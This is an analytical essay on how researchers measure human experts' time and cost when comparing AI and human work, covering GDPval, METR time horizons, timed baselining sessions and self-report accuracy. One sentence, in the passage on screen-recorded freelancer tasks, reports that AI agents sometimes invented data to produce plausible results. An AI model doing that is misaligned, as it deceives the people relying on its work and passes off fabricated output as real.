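# Measuring the time and cost of human experts in comparisons of AI and human work

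## What a speed or cost ratio needs on the human side

Researchers who study AI at work often report that a system does a job some number of times faster or cheaper than a professional. They get this ratio by dividing a human baseline by the time or cost of running the AI system. A human baseline is the time, cost or quality of human work used as the standard of comparison. Software logs the AI figure automatically, but few people routinely log the human one. Researchers have to ask for it, time the work, estimate it or infer it from a price, and these methods can give quite different numbers.

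OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had built from their own work, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide decks. On 220 of these tasks, it calculated that GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts. Those ratios fell to 1.12 for speed and 1.18 for cost when the calculation included the time of an expert who reviews GPT-5's output and redoes the task by hand if the output is not good enough. Both calculations used the same human baseline, an average of 404 minutes and $361 per task.

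The larger figures reached more people. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* reported that leading models could do the tasks "roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper" than experts. The article added that this covered only the model's time generating an answer and the fee for using it, and left out the human involvement that a real workplace would need.

### The naive ratio

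Patwardhan and colleagues call the larger figure the naive ratio. For time it is H_T/M_T, where H_T is the average time a human takes per task and M_T is the average time the model takes. For cost it is H_C/M_C, the same ratio using average costs. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents per task, calculated from the published figures. The ratio is called naive because it makes no allowance for review, failure or differences in quality.

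The ratio is average human time divided by average AI time, so long tasks count more than short ones. Suppose one task takes a person 60 minutes and the AI 1 minute, while another takes the person 600 minutes and the AI 20. The AI is 60 times faster on the first and 30 times faster on the second. The average of those two ratios is 45, but dividing total human time by total AI time gives 31. Experts estimated that the 220 GDPval tasks take anywhere from half an hour to 100 hours each, so a few very long tasks can change the overall ratio considerably.

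A naive ratio can also rank a weaker system above a stronger one, because it ignores the quality of the work. GPT-4o, an older and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-5, came out 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper than the experts, well ahead of GPT-5 on both measures. But in blind comparisons, expert graders preferred GPT-4o's deliverable to the human one only 12.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for GPT-5.

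### Hours, price, scope and quality

The human cost is hours of work multiplied by a price per hour. In GDPval, $361 for 404 minutes comes to about $54 an hour. An error in either factor carries over in full to the ratio, however carefully the AI side is measured. If the hours are double the true figure, the system looks twice as fast as it is. If the hourly price is also doubled, the system's cost advantage looks four times as large as it is.

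A figure for human hours needs a description of the work it covers. According to the research group Epoch AI, a GDPval task consists of a prompt, sometimes with reference files, and the output is a set of files, typically in Microsoft Office formats. Somebody has therefore worked out what the client wants before the expert starts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts supply the full context, whereas in a real job it often takes effort to discover what the task is. They also left out tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The 404 minutes therefore cover only the time to answer a complete brief, and a consulting project that ended in the same document would probably take longer.

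Quality matters just as much, because an accountant might produce a rough reconciliation in two hours and one fit for an auditor in six. The GDPval researchers used the expert's own deliverable as the standard, rather than an absolute one. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) included quality in the time calculation. They ran five openly available AI models on the same 220 tasks and had another AI model compare each output with an expert's. If the output won or tied, they counted the time saved as the expert's hours minus the tested model's running time. If it lost, they counted no time saved. This rule is harsh on output that a person could have repaired in ten minutes, but it prevents fast failures from counting as speed.

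### Active time, labour hours and elapsed time

The question of how long a task took has several correct answers. For example, an analyst drafts a report in five hours and a colleague checks it in one, but the draft waits in the colleague's inbox for a couple of nights, and the client receives the report four days after ordering it.

The analyst's active time, which excludes breaks and waiting, is five hours. The labour hours, which are the total active time of everyone involved, are six. The elapsed time is four days, or 96 hours. If an AI system writes the report in six minutes, the speed ratio is 50 based on the analyst's active time, 60 based on labour hours and 960 based on elapsed time. Counting the four days as eight-hour working days would give a ratio of 320.

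Completion time, the usual human figure in these comparisons, should measure the hours of human labour needed to produce a deliverable of the required quality. Multiplying those hours by an hourly price gives the labour cost. The hours exclude time a draft spends waiting in an inbox, which the analyst isn't paid for but which may matter a great deal to the client.

AI times, by contrast, are usually elapsed times. GDPval takes them from response times in OpenAI's usage records, and Zeinali and colleagues measure the time until a run stops, including tool use. A naive ratio therefore tends to divide human labour time by machine elapsed time, which does not quite answer any practical question. A client who wants to know how much sooner a report will arrive needs elapsed time on both sides, including the time work waits in an inbox. An employer who wants to know how much labour the system saves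 needs to compare the human's working time with the time people spend writing instructions for the AI and checking its result. The four and a half minutes of machine time hardly matter to that comparison.

Some recent studies record these quantities separately. Zeinali and colleagues used records that give separate figures for the expert's active time, the time spent waiting for the AI, and the total when experts worked with an AI assistant. For experts working alone, the records divide the time into reading the prompt, using the source files, doing the task and checking it.

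METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, went further and made active time the unit of its experiment. The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight hours of active human time to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Both times are in human hours, and the comparison fixes the quality at the same level. The ratio is much smaller than 90 and much easier to interpret, although it compares two AI tools and doesn't include unaided humans.

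### Where the hours and the prices come from

Human times come from self-reports, timed sessions or estimates. A self-reported time is one that the expert states, with no observer or software recording it. The GDPval hours are self-reported, and other members of the occupation checked them. In a timed session, researchers record how long a person takes to attempt the task. This person is often a baseliner, someone the researchers have hired to attempt it. An estimate is a judgement of how long the work would take, made without anyone doing it.

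Estimated human times are more common than readers may think. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of 228 test tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The other 26 times were estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time, but they matter most for judging the strongest systems.

Researchers can measure the cost of human work by its market price or by a wage rate. A market price is what a client pays for the finished job, such as a freelancer's fee, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many hours it took. With a wage rate, the researcher multiplies the hours worked by an hourly wage. Patwardhan and colleagues used the median hourly wage that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for each occupation. The two measures can give very different costs for the same work, since a freelancer's fee also has to cover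 equipment, taxes and the unpaid hours spent finding clients.

### Time horizons

The most closely documented human timings come from research that used them to measure AI ability rather than to compare speed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, chose human time as their scale because they wanted one that would be meaningful outside of tests. A system's 50% time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. METR has maintained the measure since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in an appendix to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* how they estimate difficulty and collect human baselines.

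METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to make an attempt, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the others it relies on experts' estimates or on completion times from quality-assurance tests of the task. It then runs the AI system on every task, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

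p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human completion time of a task, p(t) is the chance that the system succeeds at it, h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person one hour.

The formula does not include the AI's own running time. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the system itself might spend five minutes or five hours on such a task. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours. It is not a speed ratio or a length of time for which the system can work alone. METR gives only a rough estimate of speed, saying that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It does not publish exact times because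 they vary so much with the agent's set-up and the company that hosts the model.

The hours in a time horizon also cover a narrower kind of work than labour hours in general. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes them as serial human labour, in which each step depends on the ones before. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand labour hours, but METR would treat them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem and finish in an hour.

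Human time is a usable but uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

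According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and how often models succeeded at it in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Either the price is a poor measure of the hours a task takes, or the hours are a poor measure of its difficulty. The METR author says they don't know the reason.

An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor changes both time horizons and speed ratios, but not the rate at which horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. If the times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version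 of the analysis. If the human times behind GDPval were 2.3 times too long, GPT-5's naive speed ratio would fall from 90 to 39.

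## Times reported by the experts themselves

Asking an expert how long a job took is the cheapest way to get a human time, and it works even for jobs that would take weeks to observe. GDPval relies on it for all its tasks, so its speed ratios of 90 and 1.12 depend on how accurately professionals can report how long their own work took. Two other benchmarks have compared such figures with the time people actually took, and health researchers have compared surgeons' reports with operating-room records for two decades.

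### How GDPval collected its times

Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one in ten of the professionals who applied. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those accepted had an average of 14 years in the occupation. The expert who wrote each task stated how long the work takes in the real world.

Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the supplied material. Another reviewer kept asking for changes until the task was good enough. Reviewers from the occupation also checked the stated times and corrected errors, although Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the experts may still have guessed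 too high or too low.

In the speed calculation, only the human completion time is self-reported. Software logged how long experts took to review a model's deliverable, an average of 109 minutes, and the model's running time also comes from logs.

It is also unclear whether the experts reported the time for the original job or for the GDPval task with its complete brief. If they reported the time for the original job, it is probably too long for the task the AI received.

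An error in the stated time carries over in full to the naive ratio. It has a smaller but more awkward effect on the review-and-redo ratio, the one that allows for checking the output and redoing rejected work. For GPT-5 the calculation is

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

where 4.5 minutes is the model's running time and 0.61 is the share of tasks the expert has to redo. The human time appears both above and below the line, which dampens the error, but the ratio starts so close to 1 that a moderate error matters. If the true human time were 291 minutes, the ratio would be exactly 1. The experts would only have to have overstated their hours by 39% for GPT-5's time saving to vanish.

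### Two averages for the same tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues give two different average times for the 220 public tasks. The speed calculation uses 404 minutes, or 6.73 hours, which fits the seven hours they mention in their introduction. A table in the appendix gives a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5.0.

The 404-minute average seems to use one figure per task, the time its writer stated, after any corrections. The 9.49-hour average may combine several experts' answers for each task before averaging across tasks. The table labels that row "Avg time to complete" and lists it beside experts' ratings of difficulty and quality. In the 2025 version, Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated each task's dollar value from an "average estimated completion time". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they changed that description to the time reported by the task's writer.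 They kept both averages and did not explain the difference between them.

The prices make the difference between the two average times harder to explain. The table's mean value of $398.46 for 9.49 hours works out at $42 an hour, compared with $54 in the speed calculation. The extra 2.76 hours add only $37 to the cost of a task, or less than $14 an hour, even though both calculations use median wages for the same occupations. The longer average therefore can't come from multiplying every task's time by the same factor, which would leave the hourly rate unchanged. Averaging within occupations first wouldn't explain the difference either, because each of the 44 occupations supplies five tasks. Perhaps the two averages treat outliers differently.

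GPT-5's naive speed ratio would be 127 instead of 90 with 9.49 hours as the human time, and 67 with the median of five hours. The mean is far above the median because a few tasks are very long. The longest public task, at 100 hours, alone adds 27 minutes to the mean. In the full set of 1,320 tasks, the longest stated time is 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

### Benchmarks that compared stated and actual times

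*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) lists the estimated and actual human hours for six benchmarks of long tasks, but leaves GDPval's actual hours blank. Only two benchmarks have both figures. The estimates were too high for APEX-Agents and too low for the paper's own benchmark.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who also estimated how long a professional would need for each. Other experts, who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, did 96 of them from scratch. The estimates for these 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours, and the work took an average of 1.37 hours.

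Vidgen and colleagues report this as an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%. That doesn't match the figures for the 96 tasks, which give

1.70 − 1.37 = 0.33 hours, and 0.33 / 1.37 = 24%

The published numbers fit the mean estimate for all 480 tasks, which was 1.82 hours:

1.82 − 1.37 = 0.45 hours, and 0.45 / 1.37 = 33%

The 24% figure is better because the second calculation compares estimates for the whole benchmark with actual times for only a fifth of it. If GDPval's experts had overstated their times by 24%, GPT-5's naive speed ratio would fall from 90 to 73 and its review-and-redo ratio from 1.12 to 1.04. But GDPval's tasks are several times longer, and errors in estimating short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

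The results from FrontierFinance give reason to doubt that they do. Its 25 tasks ask for complete financial models, which are large spreadsheets that forecast a company's accounts or estimate its value. Krumdick and colleagues had experts build ten of them, two of each type.

| Type of model | Estimated hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | 12–16 | 20 and 17 |
| Three-statement (linked company accounts) | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
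| Leveraged buyout (purchase with borrowed money) | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Lender | 10–12 | 7.5 and 6.5 |
| Discounted cash flow (valuation from future cash) | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |

The estimates averaged 12.5 hours, but the work took an average of 18.3, so the estimates were almost a third too low. About two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the pair of three-statement models. GPT-5.4 took 0.97 hours on average, so it was 19 times faster than the experts based on their actual times and 13 times faster based on the estimates.

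The estimates also vary much less than the actual times, ranging from 8 to 16 hours while the work took 6.5 to 35. People who know roughly how long such jobs usually take may give a figure close to that usual time, which is too high for quick jobs and too low for slow ones. If GDPval's experts did the same, their longest tasks took even longer than they said, and those tasks have the most influence on the mean. Ten tasks are too few to settle this. The actual times are all in whole or half hours, so they are probably somewhat rounded too.

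### Surgeons' times and Medicare fees

Surgery offers much more evidence, because hospitals record when operations start and finish. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, sets doctors' fees partly by how long each service usually takes. Medical specialty societies survey their members about these times, and a committee of doctors called the RUC uses the answers to recommend values to the government. An essay for the health-policy foundation NIHCM, based on interviews with current and former participants in the committee, praises their dedication but repeats other researchers' doubts about the survey data.

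*Validation of physician survey estimates of surgical time using operating room logs* (McCall, Cromwell and Braun, 2006) was the first study to check the surveys against recorded operating times. Across 60 procedures, the surveyed times averaged 31 minutes longer than the logged times.

*Estimating surgical procedure times using anesthesia billing data and operating room records* later found the same tendency in much larger samples. It combined 3.0 million records from anaesthetists' bills and operating rooms to estimate times for 921 procedures. Its estimates were shorter than Medicare's for 78% of them.

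The size of the error varies a lot between operations. Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians overestimate time that translates to their Medicare payments, study finds* describes a comparison based on operations at two academic hospitals from 2013 to 2016. The fee schedule overstated the time for a first hip replacement by 18% and for a first knee replacement by 23%. For revision operations, in which surgeons replace or repair an existing artificial joint, it overstated the time by 61% for hips and 48% for knees. Revisions are less routine, which may make their typical time harder to judge.

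However, Chan, Huynh and Studdert (2019), in *Accuracy of Valuations of Surgical Procedures in the Medicare Fee Schedule*, compared the committee's times for common operations with those in a surgical registry and found no general tendency to overstate them. The differences were large but went in both directions. The choice of procedures may explain some of the disagreement with other studies.

The newest comparison, *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons* (Reid, Yu and colleagues, 2025), supports the earlier finding. Reid and colleagues checked Medicare's times against two independent sources: operating times that hospitals had observed directly, and times estimated from anaesthesia bills. The two sources generally agreed with each other, and Medicare's times were too long on average. The paper recommends that the government consider replacing the surveys with recorded times.

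These results apply only loosely to office work. Surgeons have a financial reason to report long times, which can raise their fees, while most GDPval experts had no such direct interest. But an operation has a clear beginning and end, and a surgeon may have performed the same one hundreds of times. An analyst who wrote a market report two years ago, between meetings and other projects, has much less basis for an estimate. The surgical studies show that experienced professionals can be wrong by 20% or more about work they know well.

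### Forecasts and recollections in METR's developer trial

In a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of self-report, developers' beliefs about how much time AI saves them. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on.

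The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, with months of experience using the tools, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly with the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial is still useful as evidence about self-reports.

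Its results cast less doubt on reported human times than the headline suggests. The developers' forecasts of their time without AI correlated at 0.59 with their actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. They misjudged how much difference AI made.

The measured times were also self-reported. After finishing each task, developers wrote down how long they had spent on it, and they usually recorded their screens while working. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the recordings instead, they found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. A report made soon after a single task seems far more reliable than an impression formed over a whole study.

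But that check compares two conditions, and any error common to both cancels out. If every developer had overstated every time by 30%, the percentage slowdown would have been the same. In GDPval, an error in the reported human time doesn't cancel, because the AI time comes from a log. The developer trial therefore doesn't show that reported hours are accurate enough for a speed ratio.

People who already work with AI face a harder question when researchers ask how long their work would have taken without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. That figure depends on a human baseline that respondents had to imagine. METR also asked about the value of people's work in several ways, and two questions that should have produced roughly matching answers did not. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial,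 reported the smallest gains in value of any group. That trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared beliefs and measured effects in the same people.

On very short tasks, people seem to judge their unaided time well. In the experiment behind *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 seconds with it. The tasks actually took 93.7 seconds without AI and 86.2 seconds with it. Participants therefore expected the work to go 2.3 times as fast with AI, but it went only 1.1 times as fast, and nearly all of the error was in their estimates of the time with AI. This is encouraging for human baselines, although a minute and a half of simple work is much easier to judge than a week of professional work.

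### Why reported times go wrong

Experts who report times from memory may give a figure that is too short because they have forgotten a few dead ends, or too long for a typical job because they remember an unusually difficult client. Asking about a specific job soon after it ends reduces both problems, but GDPval's experts drew on work from anywhere in their careers.

Experts also round the times they report. In GDPval's full set of 1,320 tasks, the lower quartile of the stated times is exactly two hours, the median is four and the upper quartile is eight, which are a quarter, a half and the whole of a working day. Rounding errors largely cancel over many tasks if people round up as often as down. But if experts treat half an hour as the smallest time worth stating, they will round short jobs up more often than down.

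Experts may or may not count interruptions when they report how long a task took. Including them overstates active time, while leaving them out understates elapsed time. Someone who says that a report took two days may mean that it was their main job for two days. In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers said that they spent 47% of their time on core activities and the rest on things such as meetings, messages and administration. If that share applied to two eight-hour days, the expert would have worked on the report for about seven and a half of the 16 hours.

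Some developers in METR's later experiment found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR suggests combining questionnaires with time-use studies, which record how people spend their hours.

Experts may also understate their hours to look efficient or overstate them to justify a fee. GDPval paid its contributors by the hour, so a longer stated time did not directly earn them more. But its automated screening flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those needing only five minutes' work, which gave contributors a mild reason to present their tasks as substantial. Nobody has measured whether this affected the stated times.

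### What a second expert can correct

A second expert who reads a task without doing it can still catch obvious mistakes, such as when the writer entered days instead of hours or gave the time for a whole project when the task covers one report. If one of the 220 public tasks had a stated time of 100 hours but really took 10, correcting it would lower the mean by about 25 minutes.

Smaller errors are harder to spot, especially when everyone in the occupation makes the same one. Suppose each expert's answer contains a shared bias b and a personal error with a standard deviation of σ. If n experts answer independently and the researchers average their answers, the expected squared error for a task is

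b² + σ²/n

With five experts instead of one, the personal part falls to a fifth and the shared part stays the same. Averaging across 220 tasks already cancels most of the personal errors, so extra reviewers make the overall mean only slightly more accurate. The shared bias remains and directly affects the speed ratio. Patwardhan and colleagues also recruited their reviewers mainly from the same pool as the task writers, so the two groups probably had similar habits. A reviewer who sees the writer's figure before forming a view isn't independent either.

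Few studies have measured whether reviewing a time estimate makes it more accurate. Chan and colleagues did so for operations whose value the Medicare committee had revised. The committee's time estimate became more accurate in 47% of cases, became less accurate in 27%, and was as accurate as before in 25%. The reviews improved accuracy more often than they reduced it, but more than half brought no improvement, even though the committee could consult doctors and survey data.

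The tasks in APEX-Agents went through several rounds of review during production, but the reviews missed that the time estimates were 24% too high. The error appeared when other experts redid a sample of the tasks. Doing the same check on a fifth of GDPval's public tasks would mean redoing 44 tasks. Based on GDPval's average time and cost per task, this would take about 300 hours and cost about $16,000.

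## Timing experts while they work

Researchers can time experts as they do a task instead of relying on their memory of how long it took. The researchers then know what work the time covers, who did it, and to what standard. But a timed session costs far more than a questionnaire, and people may work differently than usual during one.

METR's time horizons depend on hundreds of such sessions, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the measure. Baseliners made more than 800 attempts at the tasks and worked for 2,529 hours in total.

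The tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult machine-learning engineering problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks are single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names.

### Running a session

Researchers first need people who can do the work. METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew the field but not the particular project, which can make the work much slower. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

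Researchers also have to decide who gets which task. If the strongest baseliners get the hardest tasks, the recorded times will rise too slowly with difficulty. ErnestScribbler says this may have happened in METR's data and has asked for the records needed to test it. Assigning tasks this way could change the measured growth rate of time horizons as well as their level.

The baseliner should get the same instructions as the AI system, including any example files. One HCAST task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. If the person can also ask the researchers what an odd example means, the person and the AI system are no longer doing the same task.

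The time also depends on which tools the experts are allowed to use. A study that bans AI measures how long the work takes without it, but may deprive experts of a tool they use every day. Letting experts choose their own tools is closer to ordinary work, but their times then depend on which AI tools were available at the time.

Researchers need a rule for when to start the clock. If it starts when the expert opens the instructions, a minute of reading adds about 11% to a nine-minute task but 0.2% to an eight-hour one. Time spent installing software or learning an unfamiliar test environment also inflates short tasks proportionally more. An employee would already have done much of this set-up, so researchers who want to time the task alone should let experts finish it before the clock starts.

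Most people can't work for eight hours without a break. Experts can record only their active time by stopping the clock for lunch, using a stopwatch or a pause button in the test software. Forgetting to pause for a 45-minute lunch adds 9% to the recorded time for an eight-hour task and 80% for a 56-minute task. Pausing can also leave out real work, since a programmer may solve the problem on a walk and spend only five minutes typing the solution.

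Finally, a person or program has to check the result, so that a quick but careless attempt isn't counted as a success. Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that are scored by programs. In HCAST, baseliners work towards a target score, and an attempt counts as successful only if it reaches that score. This makes the standard clear, but it also encourages people to stop as soon as they meet it, whereas a programmer at work might spend another hour tidying the code so that colleagues could maintain it.

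### Fixed results and fixed hours

HCAST records how long people take to reach a set result, while RE-Bench gives them eight hours and records how good their result is.

Kwa and colleagues decide whether an AI system has succeeded at a RE-Bench task by comparing its score with the average score of human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours. This design fixes the human time at eight hours. If METR had hired better engineers, the score needed for success would have risen, but the human time would have stayed the same.

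The fixed-time design suits work with no natural end. An engineer can nearly always make a program a little faster, so there is no good way to say how long the job takes until someone sets a target. Fixing the time also makes the cost of a session predictable. METR's recent comparison of two Claude models used this design.

HCAST's design directly measures how long the work takes, but only when people finish. Baseliners made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 (51%) succeeded. On the tasks that take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts (95%) succeeded.

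The 249 shortest attempts can't have taken much more than two hours altogether, so almost all of the 2,529 hours went into the other 558. That is about 4.5 hours per attempt, or 8.8 hours of work for each success, and only successes gave usable times. The longer tasks that people attempted had, on average, nearly seven attempts and between three and four successes each. Kwa and colleagues combined the times of each task's successful attempts with a geometric mean. For another 21 HCAST tasks, they used researchers' estimates.

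### Recording the screen

A screen recording doesn't depend on anyone remembering to press a button. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 sessions of people doing tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three workers for each of 16 tasks through the freelancing website Upwork, after checking their portfolios and client ratings. The workers could use any software, including AI tools, and about a quarter of their activities involved AI.

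The recording software logged every mouse and keyboard action and took a screenshot each time. An average session produced 5,831 actions, which the researchers reduced to 981 by merging runs of key presses and scrolling. They then gave the same 16 tasks to the AI agents ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents took 88.3% to 96.6% less time than the average human worker, which makes them about 8.5 to 29 times as fast. They also cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. These ratios are naive because the agents' work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. The agents were also from 2025, and some of the human work was done with AI.

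The main difficulty with such recordings is deciding which gaps in activity to count as work. The log looks the same whether a designer spends ten minutes sketching a logo on paper or making coffee. Screenshots don't help, because the software takes them only when the person does something on the computer. Counting every gap as work includes breaks, while removing every long gap leaves out work done away from the computer.

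If a fifth of the recorded human time was idle, the lower speed ratio would fall from 8.5 to 6.8. If researchers mistook thinking for idleness and cut a fifth of the time, the ratio would be too low by the same proportion. This matters more for design and writing than for copying figures into a spreadsheet, where most of the work shows up in the recording. The safest approach is probably to show people the long gaps soon afterwards and ask what they were doing.

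Recordings also miss work outside the session. A freelancer may read the brief on a phone the evening before, or ask a friend for advice. A stopwatch can include that time if the freelancer starts it, so the two methods work better together.

### Rebuilding times from edits

Some researchers use existing records. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an AI agent researches something on the web and presents it as a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The researchers estimated human times from Google Drive's editing history from when people made the reference answers.

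The history logs edits about every three minutes. Gill and colleagues counted a new working session whenever more than an hour passed between edits, then added up the lengths of the sessions by the main person working on the document. They did this for 22 tasks, one from each group of similar tasks, and the times ranged from 24 minutes to 18.8 hours.

Under the one-hour rule, a slightly longer break can greatly reduce the recorded time. Suppose someone edits a document from 9:00 to 10:00, takes a 55-minute break and edits again until 11:30. The gap is under an hour, so the method counts the break and records 2 hours and 30 minutes. If the break lasts 65 minutes instead and the person does the same amount of editing afterwards, the method records 1 hour and 35 minutes, which is 55 minutes less.

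A shorter cut-off would include less idle time but would miss more of the reading between edits. That reading is a large part of the work in KNOWS, because every task requires information from at least two websites. The method also leaves out any research before the first edit, such as 40 minutes spent reading articles before typing a title, and any checking after the last edit.

The measured times may also include work that wasn't part of the task. People used the same model documents to debug the programs that grade the AI agents' answers, so some edits may have been made to test those programs. This could explain the two longest times, 18.8 hours for slides comparing products and 14.5 hours for a reference list. The next longest is 7.3 hours. The mean for all 22 tasks is 3.8 hours, but without the two longest it falls to 2.6, close to the median of 2.3.

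The times still give a rough guide to which tasks are long. They are too uncertain for a speed ratio, because the errors can make them too long or too short and a couple of documents can change the mean by a third. Gill and colleagues don't present them as a controlled baseline.

### Dividing the time into stages

The records that Zeinali and colleagues used for GDPval split an unaided expert's time into stages, from reading the prompt to checking the result. This makes them more useful than a total time, which doesn't show which parts of the work an AI system could take over.

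This division could make a labour comparison much more realistic. Suppose that reading the request and checking the result take 30% of a five-hour task. Someone who gives the task to an AI system still has to do both, so the system might save only about three and a half hours even if it finishes in seconds. Checking someone else's work may take longer than checking one's own, which would reduce the saving. The paper gives total times but no figures for the separate stages, so readers can't do this calculation for GDPval.

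The stages are also hard to separate. An accountant who notices a strange number while writing a report will go back to the source file, fix the report and check it again, and researchers have to decide which stage that time counts towards. Waiting time is hard to classify too, since an expert who works with AI can read a source file while the model generates its answer. Counting all waiting as idle would then understate the labour.

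It is unclear whether anyone timed these experts with a clock. Zeinali and colleagues call the times "recorded" in the main text but estimates of "expected expert effort" in an appendix. The appendix gives a median of 2.34 hours for the GDPval tasks, less than half the five hours in the original GDPval paper.

Using 2.34 hours as the human time would lower GPT-5's naive speed ratio from 67 to 31, so the difference between the human times is large enough to change the conclusions drawn from either one. The longer times may include some work on the original job, done before the prompt was finished.

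### Being watched, paid and free to quit

People who know their screen is being recorded are less likely to read the news or answer private messages. They may also skip small checks and detours they would make at their own desk. Both would make the recorded time shorter than normal. But some people do worse when observed, especially on tasks that need concentration. Edit histories have the advantage that the people who made the KNOWS documents were not being timed.

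The way baseliners are paid can lengthen or shorten the time they take. With hourly pay, a baseliner earns less by finishing early. With a fixed fee of $400, finishing in four hours earns $100 an hour and finishing in eight earns $50, so the baseliner has a good reason to hurry. A bonus for speed strengthens that reason, and it can also encourage people to do only what the check requires. A bonus for success encourages them to keep trying when they would otherwise give up.

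None of these arrangements is quite like a salaried job, where people have other work waiting and a reputation to protect. A reasonable compromise is to pay by the hour, add a large bonus for meeting the standard and a smaller one for speed, and have the result checked by someone who doesn't know how long it took. Researchers should also publish the pay rules with the times, since different rules could lead two equally skilled groups to record substantially different times.

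Time limits and the freedom to quit change which times researchers see. Suppose one baseliner finishes a task in four hours and another would need 12. If the limit is eight hours, or the slower person gives up after one, the only completion time researchers record is four hours, although the average for the two people would be eight. This makes the human baseline look too fast and understates the AI's speed advantage.

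The 272 unsuccessful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks make this a serious concern for METR's times. But people may fail for reasons other than being slow, such as misreading the instructions, lacking one piece of knowledge or having something else to do that afternoon. A short note on why each attempt ended would help researchers tell these cases apart, and writing it would take almost no time compared with the session.

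### Why long tasks are rarely timed

The cost of timing a task rises at least in proportion to its length. If researchers want n successful times, pay w dollars an hour, and each attempt lasts T hours on average with a success rate of p, they should expect to pay

C = n × w × T / p

The table assumes three successful times, $100 an hour and a success rate of one half, close to the rate for METR's longer tasks.

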